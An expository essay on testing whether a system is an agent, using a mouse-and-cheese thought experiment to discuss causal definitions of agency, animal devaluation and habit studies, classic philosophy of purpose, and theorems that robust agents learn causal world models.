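Suppose the mouse understands and believes everything we tell it. The ice is as slippery as before (p = 0.75). We either leave the cheese mostly on the right (q = 0.9) or put it mostly on the left (q = 0.1), and we tell the mouse either that the cheese has moved or that it hasn't. The table shows what a mouse that wants cheese will do and how often it will get some.

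| | Told "it hasn't moved" | Told "it has moved" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese not moved (q = 0.9) | Goes right, gets cheese 70% of the time | Goes left, gets cheese 30% of the time |
| Cheese moved (q = 0.1) | Goes right, gets cheese 30% of the time | Goes left, gets cheese 70% of the time |

The mouse's choice depends only on what we told it, while its success depends on whether we told the truth. A misinformed mouse gets cheese with probability 0.30, which is worse than the 0.50 it would get by picking a direction at random. To a tester who knows only where the cheese is, the misinformed mouse in the bottom row looks as if it has a stiff leg, and the one in the top row looks as if it has gone off cheese. In fact all four mice follow the same rule. If b is the mouse's own estimate of q, it goes right when

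(2p − 1)(2b − 1) > 0

The true q doesn't appear in this rule at all.

The mouse may also believe us only in part. If it is c sure that the cheese has moved, its estimate is

b = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.9 − 0.8c

which drops below a half only when c is above a half. A mouse that is 40% sure of the move keeps going right, and it is correct to do so given what it knows. The tester sees no change in its behaviour, although we have changed its mind quite a lot.

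It would be odd to require a mouse to act on where the cheese is rather than where it believes the cheese is. If a mouse started going left as soon as the cheese moved, before it had seen, smelled or tasted anything different, we would check whether something else in the experiment had revealed the new location.

The arrow from q to the policy in the mouse's graph therefore stands for two steps. The cheese's usual place affects the mouse's estimate, and the estimate affects the policy. If we added the estimate to the graph as a separate variable, the direct arrow would disappear, because moving the cheese while holding the estimate fixed doesn't change what the mouse does. To find the arrow, the tester has to leave the estimate out of the graph and make sure in some other way that the estimate has changed.

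### Before and after the policy is chosen

The two kinds of change we met when running the test have names in research on games. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their policies and a post-policy intervention happens afterwards, so only a pre-policy intervention can reveal adaptation.

In the mathematics, a pre-policy intervention is by definition one that the agents know about. In a laboratory, however, the tester could move the cheese a week before the mouse arrives without the mouse knowing. Kenton and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the mouse could learn of the change from repeated trials that all use the new probabilities.

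The number of rounds the mouse needs to detect a move depends on how unlikely it thought a move was and on what it notices. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and starts with odds of 100 to 1 against a move. It keeps going right and notices only whether it eats. Each round without cheese multiplies the odds of a move by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each round with cheese divides them by the same amount. Failures must outnumber successes by six before a move becomes the likelier explanation, because (7/3)⁵ is about 69 and (7/3)⁶ is about 161. Once the cheese has moved, failures outnumber successes by 0.4 per round on average, so the mouse will need about 15 rounds. If it also notices which square it is on, each round is more informative, and four rounds will usually be enough. If it started with odds of a million to one against a move, perhaps because the cheese had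 been on the right for most of its life, it would need more than 40 rounds when noticing only whether it ate.

A mouse that hasn't adapted after ten rounds may still be perfectly rational. For a trained network with frozen weights and no memory, no number of rounds would be enough to learn about the change.

### When ignorance excuses everything

The awareness condition is reasonable but easy to misuse. Whenever a system fails to adapt, someone can say that it hadn't found out about the change. If we always accept this, no result will ever count as evidence that a system isn't an agent. A defender of the stiff-legged mouse could say that it wants cheese but needs a great deal of evidence before it recognizes a change.

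The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the general problem. We can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa, so we can explain any behaviour by adjusting one to suit the other. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) gives the example of an animal that screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. Nobody believes this explanation, but we need a better reason to reject it than its sounding silly.

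Bennett places two constraints on the beliefs and desires we attribute to an animal. Its beliefs have to fit its surroundings and what its senses can pick up, which we can check separately. Its basic desires have to stay fairly constant unless its condition changes in a way we can also check, as when it has just eaten. So if we say an animal has a basic desire today, we should expect it to have that desire tomorrow unless its condition has changed. If the stiff-legged mouse can see both squares, has good eyesight and has walked past the cheese on the left every day for a month, anyone who says it wants the cheese has to explain why it still doesn't know the cheese is there.

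Bennett also suggests a way to tell a belief from a reflex. If an animal gives the same alarm call to a shape in the sky, a smell and a rustle, which have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator, we have some reason to think it calls because it believes a predator is near. We could test the mouse the same way by letting it see the cheese on the left one day, smell it there another day, and find crumbs on a third. If the mouse goes left each time, it is probably responding to what these signs indicate about the cheese, since otherwise it would need a separate reflex for each.

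Psychologists who study animals have had to decide in practice how much ignorance to excuse. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept that no single experiment can refute a belief, and they give an example of how a tester can go wrong. In experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, rats learned, while hungry, to do something that got them sugar solution. Thirst later changed how hard they worked for it only if they had already had the chance to consume both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without this experience, they apparently didn't know what the solution was worth to a thirsty rat, and a tester might have concluded that they weren't working to get the solution at all.

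We know ignorance was a good excuse here because the rats' behaviour changed when the researchers supplied the missing experience. I think this kind of test is the best general answer to the charge of circularity. Anyone who blames a failure on ignorance should say what the system doesn't know and what would teach it. If we then teach it and it still fails, ignorance no longer excuses the failure.

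An appeal to ignorance may also predict the wrong pattern of behaviour. Heyes and Dickinson show this with a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. The bird was then put on an omission schedule, which withheld the food whenever it pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing, and its pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had been pecking because it mistakenly believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but those trials started it pecking again.

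People are tempted to attribute beliefs and desires even to a sunflower turning to the light, so Heyes and Dickinson think attributing them to animals won't be credible until someone can specify when it is unacceptable.

### Finding out or being retrained

Repeated trials also make it harder to tell why the mouse goes left. After 15 rounds, it may have worked out where the cheese is, or it may be stepping left because cheese followed when it did so before, and animals tend to repeat whatever was followed by food.

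A very simple rule is enough for this. Suppose the mouse repeats its last move if it got cheese and otherwise tries the other direction, like the algorithm that chose between slot machines. Before the cheese moves, this mouse goes right in 70% of rounds. Afterwards, it goes left in 70%. It remembers only what happened last time, not where the cheese usually is. It would also cope with reversed ice.

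This is a weak objection if adaptation defines agency, because the slot-machine algorithm then counts as an agent too. It matters more if adaptation is taken as evidence that a mouse has a goal and acts on what it knows. Testing that requires an experiment in which the animal can learn something relevant without being rewarded for the new behaviour.

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day. Until then, these rats had wandered much like those that never found food. On the twelfth day, after a single run with food at the end, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found it.

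One meal at the end of a run full of wrong turns can hardly have strengthened the right turns and weakened the wrong ones at 14 places. The rats had evidently learned the maze during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use what they knew. Psychologists call this latent learning. It shows that a tester can't infer ignorance from unchanged behaviour, and that animals can learn something at one time and use it later.

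We could use the same method on the mouse. The tester lets it walk on reversed ice for a few days without any cheese, so it can learn which way it slides. Then the tester puts cheese in plain view on the right and watches the mouse's first move. If it sets off to the left, past rewards for that move can't explain its behavior, because it has never got cheese by moving away from it. A simple attraction to cheese can't explain the move either. One move could be a fluke, so the tester would need many mice and would use each only once.

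### Making the food disgusting

The best-known experiments of this kind change what the animal wants. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then taught half the rats to dislike the food they had pressed for and the other half to dislike the other food. (The usual method is to make a rat feel sick after eating.) Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food for it.

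The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the others. The lever produced nothing during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brought this food and that this food was nasty. Psychologists call a test without reward a test "in extinction", and its purpose is to prevent retraining.

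The control group matters as much as the missing food because it rules out other explanations. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the whole procedure wouldn't explain the difference. Rats might also press less after discovering that the lever no longer worked, but both groups could discover this. Adams and Dickinson later used tests with food to check that the two dislikes were about equally strong. They ran the experiment twice, with the two foods on separate days the first time and alternating within each session the second, and got the same result.

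In terms of the mouse, outcome devaluation changes neither the ice nor the cheese's place, so it isn't a version of Kenton and colleagues' test. It tells us something that their test takes for granted, namely that the animal has some information about what its action leads to and uses it. (Theorists have proved that adapting well enough to enough changes requires such a world model, but a proof can't tell us whether a particular rat has noticed a particular change.)

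Heyes and Dickinson built their criteria for animal minds on both kinds of change. In a 1990 paper, and again in their reply to Allen and Bekoff, they argued that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by its thoughts unless experiments show that the action rests on the combination of a belief that it causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. We test for the belief by changing what the action causes, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome. An action that comes from both should respond to either change.

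In the standard belief test, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then gives it the same food whether or not it presses. Animals respond by pressing less. This is close to the coin toss that made the mouse's position irrelevant, and it tests adaptation directly because it changes what the action achieves. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* set out to apply both criteria to the same rats. The rats learned to press a lever and push a tilting device, and after each kind of change they chose between the two with no reward on offer. Testing the choice without reward answers the retraining objection for the belief criterion too, at least for the test itself, though the rats still had to experience the new arrangement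 to learn about it.

Allen and Bekoff thought an action could come from an animal's thoughts and still fail these tests. Heyes and Dickinson granted that this might happen, but asked how anyone would tell such an action from one with no thought behind it. I think that's a fair question about evidence, but it doesn't show that every animal that fails lacks thoughts.

### Rats that form habits, and people who mostly don't

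After moderate training, rats press less for a food they have learned to dislike, as in the 1981 devaluation experiments. But in 1982, Adams found that rats with extensive training kept pressing. Psychologists call this pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever or the box sets it off whatever the result.

Rats that have learned to dislike a food avoid eating it, so in that sense they know it is nasty, and ignorance of the food can't explain why they keep pressing the lever for it. They presumably also learned what the lever did when they started, but after too much practice, what they know no longer guides their pressing. A tester can therefore meet the awareness condition in full and still find no adaptation.

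Until 2018, only one laboratory experiment had shown the same effect of extra training in people, even though people often complain about their habits. Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks, over either one day or three, and then let them fill up on one of the snacks. The people with three days of training kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by long training.

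In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students used foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected one wrist from the machine, told the students so, and tested both pedals. They also switched off all the other shocks without telling the students, so the students were misinformed about the other wrist. Students acting on their beliefs should have kept protecting that wrist, even though it was no longer at risk. Students with more practice were no worse at ignoring the signal for the disconnected wrist.

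Another attempt used popcorn and M&Ms. Participants trained for one day had pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those trained for three days had pressed about 11,400 times. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups reduced their pressing for it equally. In a faster version that gave participants 800 milliseconds to respond, they pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

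De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or weak control over it, and the test can't distinguish the two. They also concede that longer training might have worked, and cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form.

Debate since then has largely been about what the participants knew. Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated the snack experiment and again found that extra training made no difference. But most of their participants hadn't adjusted their pressing after either one or three days of training, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and could have been collecting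 it for later.

They replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After training, they showed participants a message that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 students, 71 cut their pressing for it sharply, and most of the others cut it somewhat. A larger share cut back sharply after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what one would expect if training had formed habits. Those who adapted least also tended to rate the costly item as more pleasant, which suggests that they had misunderstood or missed the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar link between ratings and pressing when they reanalysed the snack data from the two earlier teams.

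This is a good argument against the claim that one day is enough, but the link between ratings and change in pressing is modest. The rank correlation was 0.32 with the money and between 0.20 and 0.28 with the snacks, so misunderstanding accounts for only a small part of the differences between people, at least as far as one rating can measure it. Some of the remaining differences came from the scoring. A few people who never pressed for the devalued item still counted as not adapting, because they had hardly pressed before it was devalued.

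*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it changed the effects of people's actions. During training, pressing a key in a given second brought coins with probability 0.6, and not pressing brought none. In the test, pressing still brought coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now brought them with probability 0.9. In the first of three experiments, 50 students practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. They pressed in about 90% of the available seconds before the change, but afterwards in only 38% for the well-practised response and 36% for the other, so practice again made no real difference.

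After each block, Molinero and colleagues also asked participants to rate how far their pressing caused (100) or prevented (−100) the coins. The average rating for the well-practised response fell from 47 before the change to −26 after it, but the later ratings varied widely. In all three experiments, people who still thought that pressing brought coins tended to keep pressing. The researchers conclude that these people were pursuing the reward under a false belief, like the mouse we told "it hasn't moved".

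I think this is right for many of them, but the habit may also have caused the ignorance. Pressing paid exactly what it had paid before, so anyone who pressed in every second would have seen no sign of the change. Someone who rested for 12 of the 120 seconds would have got coins in about 11 of them and would almost certainly have noticed. The instructions explained that coins could arrive without pressing, but a person with a strong enough habit would never have stopped to look, and would then have sincerely reported that pressing worked. The mouse is easier to test, because moving the cheese makes its existing behavior less successful. A tester who has the choice should pick a change the system can notice even if it keeps behaving as before.

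None of this rules out habits in people. Molinero and colleagues describe work by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised a set of responses and then had to learn a new set. The well-practised people fell back on the old responses more often when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but with more time the effect vanished. They knew the new rule throughout but needed time to apply it. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that a game on people's own phones produced habits and that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, though the most engaged players were more likely to keep adapting. Molinero and colleagues call this sort of approach promising but want to see whether it is robust. For now, it seems that people can form habits in days but usually override them when they know about a change and have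 time to think.

### How to tell what a system knows

To answer both objections, the tester needs evidence of knowledge other than the behaviour under test. With animals, the simplest evidence is their behaviour in another situation. A rat that leaves the food in its bowl knows the food is nasty, whatever it does at the lever. We could check the mouse similarly by carrying it to firm ground halfway between the end squares and seeing where it starts to dig for cheese. Such evidence is never fully independent, since a mouse with a stiff leg may also be slow to dig on the left. When no second behaviour is available, it helps to supply the missing experience, as Dickinson and Dawson did.

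Testers can ask people what they know. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get different snacks, and must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt brings which snack before they continue. They then hear that one snack has lost some of its value, and choose without seeing any results. Anyone who fails at that point knew what the tilts did, so the tester has already ruled out that kind of ignorance. Questions asked afterwards, as in most of the studies above, are weaker evidence because people may adjust their answers to fit what they have just done. But asking about a change before the test may alert people to something they would otherwise have missed.

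Machines are easier to test in this respect because we can switch off their learning, which we can't do with a rat. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* describes a simulation with between one and 40 training sessions before the test. In one version, the researchers stopped all learning after training and compared tests with and without devaluation. Any difference must then come from what the program had already learned, so they didn't need to rely on withholding the reward.

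With a language model, the tester also has a complete record of the text in the model's context. If the prompt says that the ice now works in reverse, we know that the model has received this information, but not whether it has understood it. We can check by asking the model where a step to the right will lead. To keep the question from alerting the model to the change before it acts, we can run two copies on the same text and have one answer the question while the other acts. Even a model that answers correctly may not use the information when it acts, as the overtrained rats show. Some researchers try to determine what information a network has from its internal activations instead of asking it.

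## When behaviour changes: what a positive result shows

Suppose the tester changes the ice so that the mouse slides the opposite way from where it heads, and the mouse has time to learn this and starts heading away from the cheese. It has adapted, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But many things behave differently when conditions change, and few people would say that all of them want something. Engineers and philosophers argued about this long before mechanised causal graphs existed, because they also hoped to define purpose by how flexible behaviour is.

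### Purpose as flexible behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as aimed at a final condition, in which the behaving object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock has no purpose in this sense, because its hands aren't heading for any final position. They singled out negative feedback, where the object keeps using its remaining distance from the goal to correct its movement, as a torpedo does when it homes in on its target. A cat chasing a mouse does something more advanced, since it runs to where the mouse will be.

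Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) introduced "directive correlation", which involves a response R, a circumstance E at the same moment, and a later outcome G. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, in respect of G, if there is some earlier event C such that:

1. if C had been different, within some range, R and E would both have been different;
2. every pair of R and E that would have resulted leads to G, while mismatched pairs don't.

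A mouse stands on a firm floor and can see the cheese. Where the tester puts the cheese (C) determines both where the cheese is when the mouse moves (E) and, through what the mouse sees, which way the mouse goes (R). The mouse gets a meal (G) when it goes to the side where the cheese is, whether left or right, and not when it goes to the other side.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite took plasticity to be the mark of purpose. A system is plastic if it can reach the same goal by different routes in different circumstances. Braithwaite used "variancy" for the set of circumstances in which a system reaches the goal from a given starting state. If a mouse gets to the cheese when only the left door is shut, when only the right door is shut and when both are open, but not when both are shut, its variancy has three members. If all the circumstances likely to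 arise are in this set, we can predict that the mouse will succeed.

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel called a system directively organised with respect to a state G, such as normal body temperature, if a change in one variable would by itself take the system out of G, but other variables then change to compensate. He also required the variables to be independent at any one moment, so that any value of one could occur with any value of another.

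Under all four definitions, a mouse that walks by reflex towards any cheese it sees counts as an agent. None of the definitions depends on what the mouse does when walking towards the cheese no longer works.

### A ball in a bowl

A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. It takes a different path from each starting place, so its variancy is very large. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could exclude it because they called behaviour active only if the object supplies the energy for it, and a rolling ball doesn't. Braithwaite answered that a purpose explains something only if we know the variancy from experience rather than by working it out from physical laws. On that view, though, a mouse's purposes would stop explaining anything once physiologists understood the mouse well enough to work out its variancy from those laws.

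Nagel's independence condition seems better at excluding the ball, but only under some descriptions. The ball's distance from the bottom fixes the force that pushes it back, so these two variables aren't independent. But if we describe the ball by its position and speed, any position can occur with any speed at a given moment. The ball then appears to qualify again, because a nudge changes its position and its speed then changes in a way that brings it back.

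The second condition for a terminal arrow excludes the ball without a rule about energy or independence. Suppose a bell rings whenever the ball comes to rest at the bottom, and we want to know whether the ball is trying to ring it. If we rewire the bell to ring only for objects resting near the rim, the ball still rolls to the bottom, so no arrow runs from the bell's mechanism to the ball's. Tilting the bowl does change where the ball settles. But the ball would settle in the same place in the tilted bowl if we removed the bell and nothing else depended on where it came to rest, so its response to the tilt doesn't depend on the effects of settling there. Similarly, if we pin the ball to the side of the bowl with a finger, it keeps pressing downhill even though the pressing doesn't move it.

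The same condition excludes pendulums, stretched springs and anything else that runs down to a resting state. It also excludes some of the older writers' favourite examples of purpose. If we cross the torpedo's rudder cables, it will steer away from its target and never learn to do otherwise. In very humid air, people keep sweating even though sweat hardly evaporates and so hardly cools them. Sweating would therefore qualify only if we included the evolution that produced it, much like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot pan. Nagel wanted to identify what a body regulating its temperature shares with a person pursuing an aim, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition separates the two.

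### Absent goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raised two difficulties for definitions of this kind. One is that an animal may look for something that isn't there. If the tester puts out no cheese one day, the mouse may still search the right-hand square. The 1943 definition requires an object for the mouse to reach a definite relation to, and in this case there is none.

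Braithwaite could reply that the mouse would have reached the cheese in other circumstances, but in others it would also have reached a crust of bread or a warm nest. Its behaviour is plastic with respect to all of these, so the definition doesn't explain why we say it is looking for cheese. This is Scheffler's second difficulty, that one piece of behaviour may fit several goals.

The causal definition still applies when there is no cheese. Whether the mouse gets cheese is a variable, and on a day without any its value is 0. The test concerns how the mouse's policy would change if the chances of getting cheese were different, which can be answered even when there is none. An alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone is a harder case. No tester can make one recipe produce the stone more often than another, so nobody can change the mechanism. The tester could forge an old manuscript that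 recommends mercury over lead, and the alchemist would probably switch to mercury, but that changes only what the alchemist believes.

The test also reduces the second difficulty. If bread and cheese have always been in the same place, the tester can separate them and see which one the mouse's policy follows. This doesn't work for outcomes the tester can't separate, which limits how precisely we can name a goal.

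### A river that passes

Plant roots might pass both checks without having a goal, but they are alive. A river that divides around an island is a nonliving candidate. The water wears down the bed on both sides, and a deeper channel draws more water. If the rock on the left is softer, the left channel deepens faster and eventually takes most of the flow. The same would happen on the right if the softer rock were there.

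Now suppose we line both channels with concrete, so that the water wears nothing away. The flow no longer depends on which rock is softer. Unlike the ball, the river was responding because of what its flow brought about. If we leave out the early years and merge the later ones, as Kenton and colleagues do with the slot machines, we get a terminal arrow from the mechanism of erosion to the rule that divides the water. Algorithm 2 then reports an agent that chooses where to flow and cares about eroding rock. (The theorem that guarantees the algorithm's results doesn't rule this out, because it takes the absence of such false positives as an assumption.)

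The river is a very simple agent if adaptation defines agency, but a false positive if adaptation is only evidence of a goal.

Either way, the river adjusts to very few changes. If a device made water on the left wear down the bed on the right, and vice versa, the water would have to flow right to erode the soft rock on the left. But this would deepen the left channel and draw the water back. More of it would probably end up on the left, wearing down the hard rock on the right. A mouse that learns to walk away from the cheese on reversed ice does better. A single adaptation may show only that a response depends on its own effects.

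### A stored answer for everything

A system can also handle every change without reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an intelligent conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and produces its next line. Block concluded that the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster.

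We can imagine a toy mouse built the same way. After each round it records whether it got cheese, then looks up its next move in a table. Forty rounds can produce 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) different sequences of results, and its maker has worked out the best move after each sequence. This toy will go left when the cheese moves and learn to walk away from the cheese on reversed ice. If the tester always puts it down on the right, it won't change direction when the cheese moves, provided its maker allowed for that starting position. It therefore passes the test, including both checks for a terminal arrow.

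One reply is that the table contains the right moves because its maker put them there. Somebody had to work out a trillion moves, and would have worked out different ones if ice made mice slide uphill. The table is then in the same position as a thermostat with a built-in reversal rule. The toy's success is therefore good evidence that a goal shaped its behaviour at some point, since a table filled in at random would have almost no chance of containing the right moves.

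Another reply is that agency doesn't require reasoning. Block's argument was about intelligence, and the adaptation definition places no condition on how a system arrives at its new policy. Dennett's view that being a believer doesn't depend on a system's internal workings would support this reply.

The two replies are hard to combine, because the first credits the toy's success to its maker and the second to the toy itself. The second seems the better defence of the definition, since it would be odd to call the river an agent but not a toy mouse that copes with every change in front of it. But the first matters more to someone who uses adaptation as evidence, because it explains why success on so many tests can't be a coincidence.

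The table is also impractical. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that an infinite look-up table could imitate an agent perfectly, but that real machine learning models have limited memory. A table that lists the best move for three probabilities in steps of 0.01 needs about a million entries, and one for ten probabilities needs about 10²⁰. A short calculation could replace either table, so a system with limited memory that does well across so many conditions is probably calculating something.

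### What a side option reveals

Even if we know nothing about how a system works, we can infer from its choices what information it must contain. We learn little from the ordinary mouse test, though. If the cheese is always on the right (q = 1), a mouse that goes right must put its chance of keeping its footing above 0.5, but it would make the same choice whether it put that chance at 0.51 or 0.99.

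Suppose the tester adds a lever in the middle square that gives cheese with a known probability r, whatever the ice is like. Going right gives cheese with probability p, which the mouse estimates as p̂. If p̂ is above a half, the mouse should go right when r is below p̂ and pull the lever when r is above it.

| Lever's chance of cheese, r | Mouse with p̂ = 0.75 | Mouse with p̂ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
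| 0.50 | Goes right | Goes right |
| 0.65 | Goes right | Pulls lever |
| 0.70 | Goes right | Pulls lever |
| 0.80 | Pulls lever | Pulls lever |

The tester can find p̂ by gradually raising r and noting where the mouse switches. If the cheese is on the right only 90% of the time, the mouse should switch at r = 0.1 + 0.8p̂, so a switch at 0.70 would again mean that p̂ is 0.75. If q is 0.5, the mouse switches at r = 0.5 whatever it thinks of the ice, so the tester learns nothing about p̂.

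The point at which the mouse switches shows its estimate of p, which may be wrong. But if no choice ever lowers its chance of cheese by more than 0.05 compared with the best option, it must switch within 0.05 of the true p. So a mouse that chooses well at every value of r must have fairly accurate information about the ice.

### Adapting to many changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They measure how well an agent does by its regret, the difference between the average utility that the best policy would get and what the agent gets. They assume that:

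1. the agent's decision affects its utility directly, and doesn't influence anything else that matters to the utility;
2. no single policy is best in all surroundings;
3. the agent is told what has changed, and has low regret after every change in a large set.

The set contains every "local" change, such as fixing a variable at some value or swapping its values, and every random mixture of these. The tester must also know the utility function and the list of variables. By Theorem 1, for almost all such problems, the policies of an agent with no regret determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. Theorem 2 extends this to an agent whose regret is at most δ. That agent's policies determine an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, by Theorem 3, anyone with a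 good causal model can work out good policies.

The exceptions to "almost all" are finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable made the cheese vary more in size without changing the average, a mouse that cared only about the average could ignore it.

The mouse on ice breaks the first assumption because its move affects whether it eats only through its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. We can satisfy the assumption by making the floor firm, so that the mouse gets the cheese exactly when it moves toward it.

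The proof looks for the point at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose we want to find q, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse currently goes right. We tell the mouse that a round will be an ordinary one with probability m, and that otherwise we will put the cheese on the left. Going right now succeeds with probability mq and going left with probability 1 − mq. These are equal when

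m = 1 / (2q)

If the mouse starts going right when m passes 0.556, q must be 0.9. Like the side option, the mixture lets us compare a known quantity with one we want to find. For variables further back, the proof repeats this process. Once we know how the cheese's location affects the utility, we can find how another variable affects the cheese's location, and so on.

The mouse's response also reveals which way the causes run. Suppose a lamp is usually on when the cheese is on the left. The lamp may control the machine that puts out the cheese, or the machine may control the lamp. If we switch the lamp on by hand and tell the mouse so, it should go left in the first case but ignore the lamp in the second. A mouse that knew only that the lamp and the cheese go together couldn't get both cases right. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients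 have had a treatment. To make good decisions there from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

"From the first day" matters because Richens and Everitt consider agents that adapt without retraining, while a mouse can also adapt by trial and error, like the one that repeats its last move after a meal and otherwise changes direction. That mouse gets cheese in 58% of rounds, compared with 70% for the best policy. It never closes this gap, so even if the theorem extends to the ice, it would show little about what the mouse knows.

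*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, another LessWrong post, objects that telling an agent about each change directly is unnatural, because real agents have to find out through their senses. One of the two researchers agreed in a comment, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can do the harder task must therefore have at least the knowledge that the easier one requires. This answers the objection only for agents that do well straight away, not for those that do badly until they have learned.

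### Handling many goals requires one too

A second theorem keeps the world fixed and changes the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts instructions such as "reach this state, then take that action". They assume that:

1. the world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
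2. the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time;
3. the agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random;
4. for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Here the agent's decisions may influence the world, so the ice is no obstacle. If P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, we can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy whose error is at most

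√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has probability 0.75, an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1 must estimate that probability to within about 0.065. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error can't exceed about 0.19. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, even a perfect agent could be off by more than 4 in 1,000 on goals of the same length.

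The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a mouse that understands instructions will set off to the right ten times, starting from the middle each time. It can choose to aim for keeping its footing at most k times or more than k times. The second goal is easier when k is small, but the first becomes easier as k rises. If the mouse's chance p of keeping its footing on each attempt is 0.75, a perfect mouse switches to the first goal at k = 8, because it has a 53% chance of keeping its footing eight times or more but only a 24% chance of doing so nine times or more. From that switch, we can infer that p is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the mouse would switch at k = 75, which puts p between about 0.744 and 0.754.

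A second result in the paper explains why the goals need several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is more likely to lead to the state it wants, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy gives no useful bound on any single probability.

Comparing the two theorems shows that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new surroundings than to cope with new goals. If the lamp and the cheese always change at the same moment, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which of them controls the other. It needs to know this only if someone may interfere with one of them. The adaptation test is therefore better than simply giving a system many tasks, at least for a tester who wants to know whether the system understands causes.

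### How much does a real agent have to know?

Both theorems require a lot of the agent. It has to pursue goals that few mice will ever have, such as keeping its footing at most eight times out of ten. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, write that this class of goals "feels unnatural". They ask instead what we learn from a policy that is best for a single reward. If a world has n states with m actions in each, and we start with no idea how it works, learning the best policy gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it.

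For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used in their experiments, this is about 46 bits. Describing such a world fully takes 1,900 separate probabilities. For a mouse that chooses once between left and right, the same reasoning gives one bit, which is whether p is above or below a half. So an agent that is perfect at one task may know very little about the world.

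*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that one failure rate holds for all goals. It proves that if an imperfect agent acts only on its present state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal long enough that the agent fails at it more often than that. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each step would do only 37% as well as possible over 100 steps, and less than 1% as well over 500. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the length of the goals first, but it undermines the idea that we could learn as much as we like about the world from such an agent by giving it longer and longer goals.

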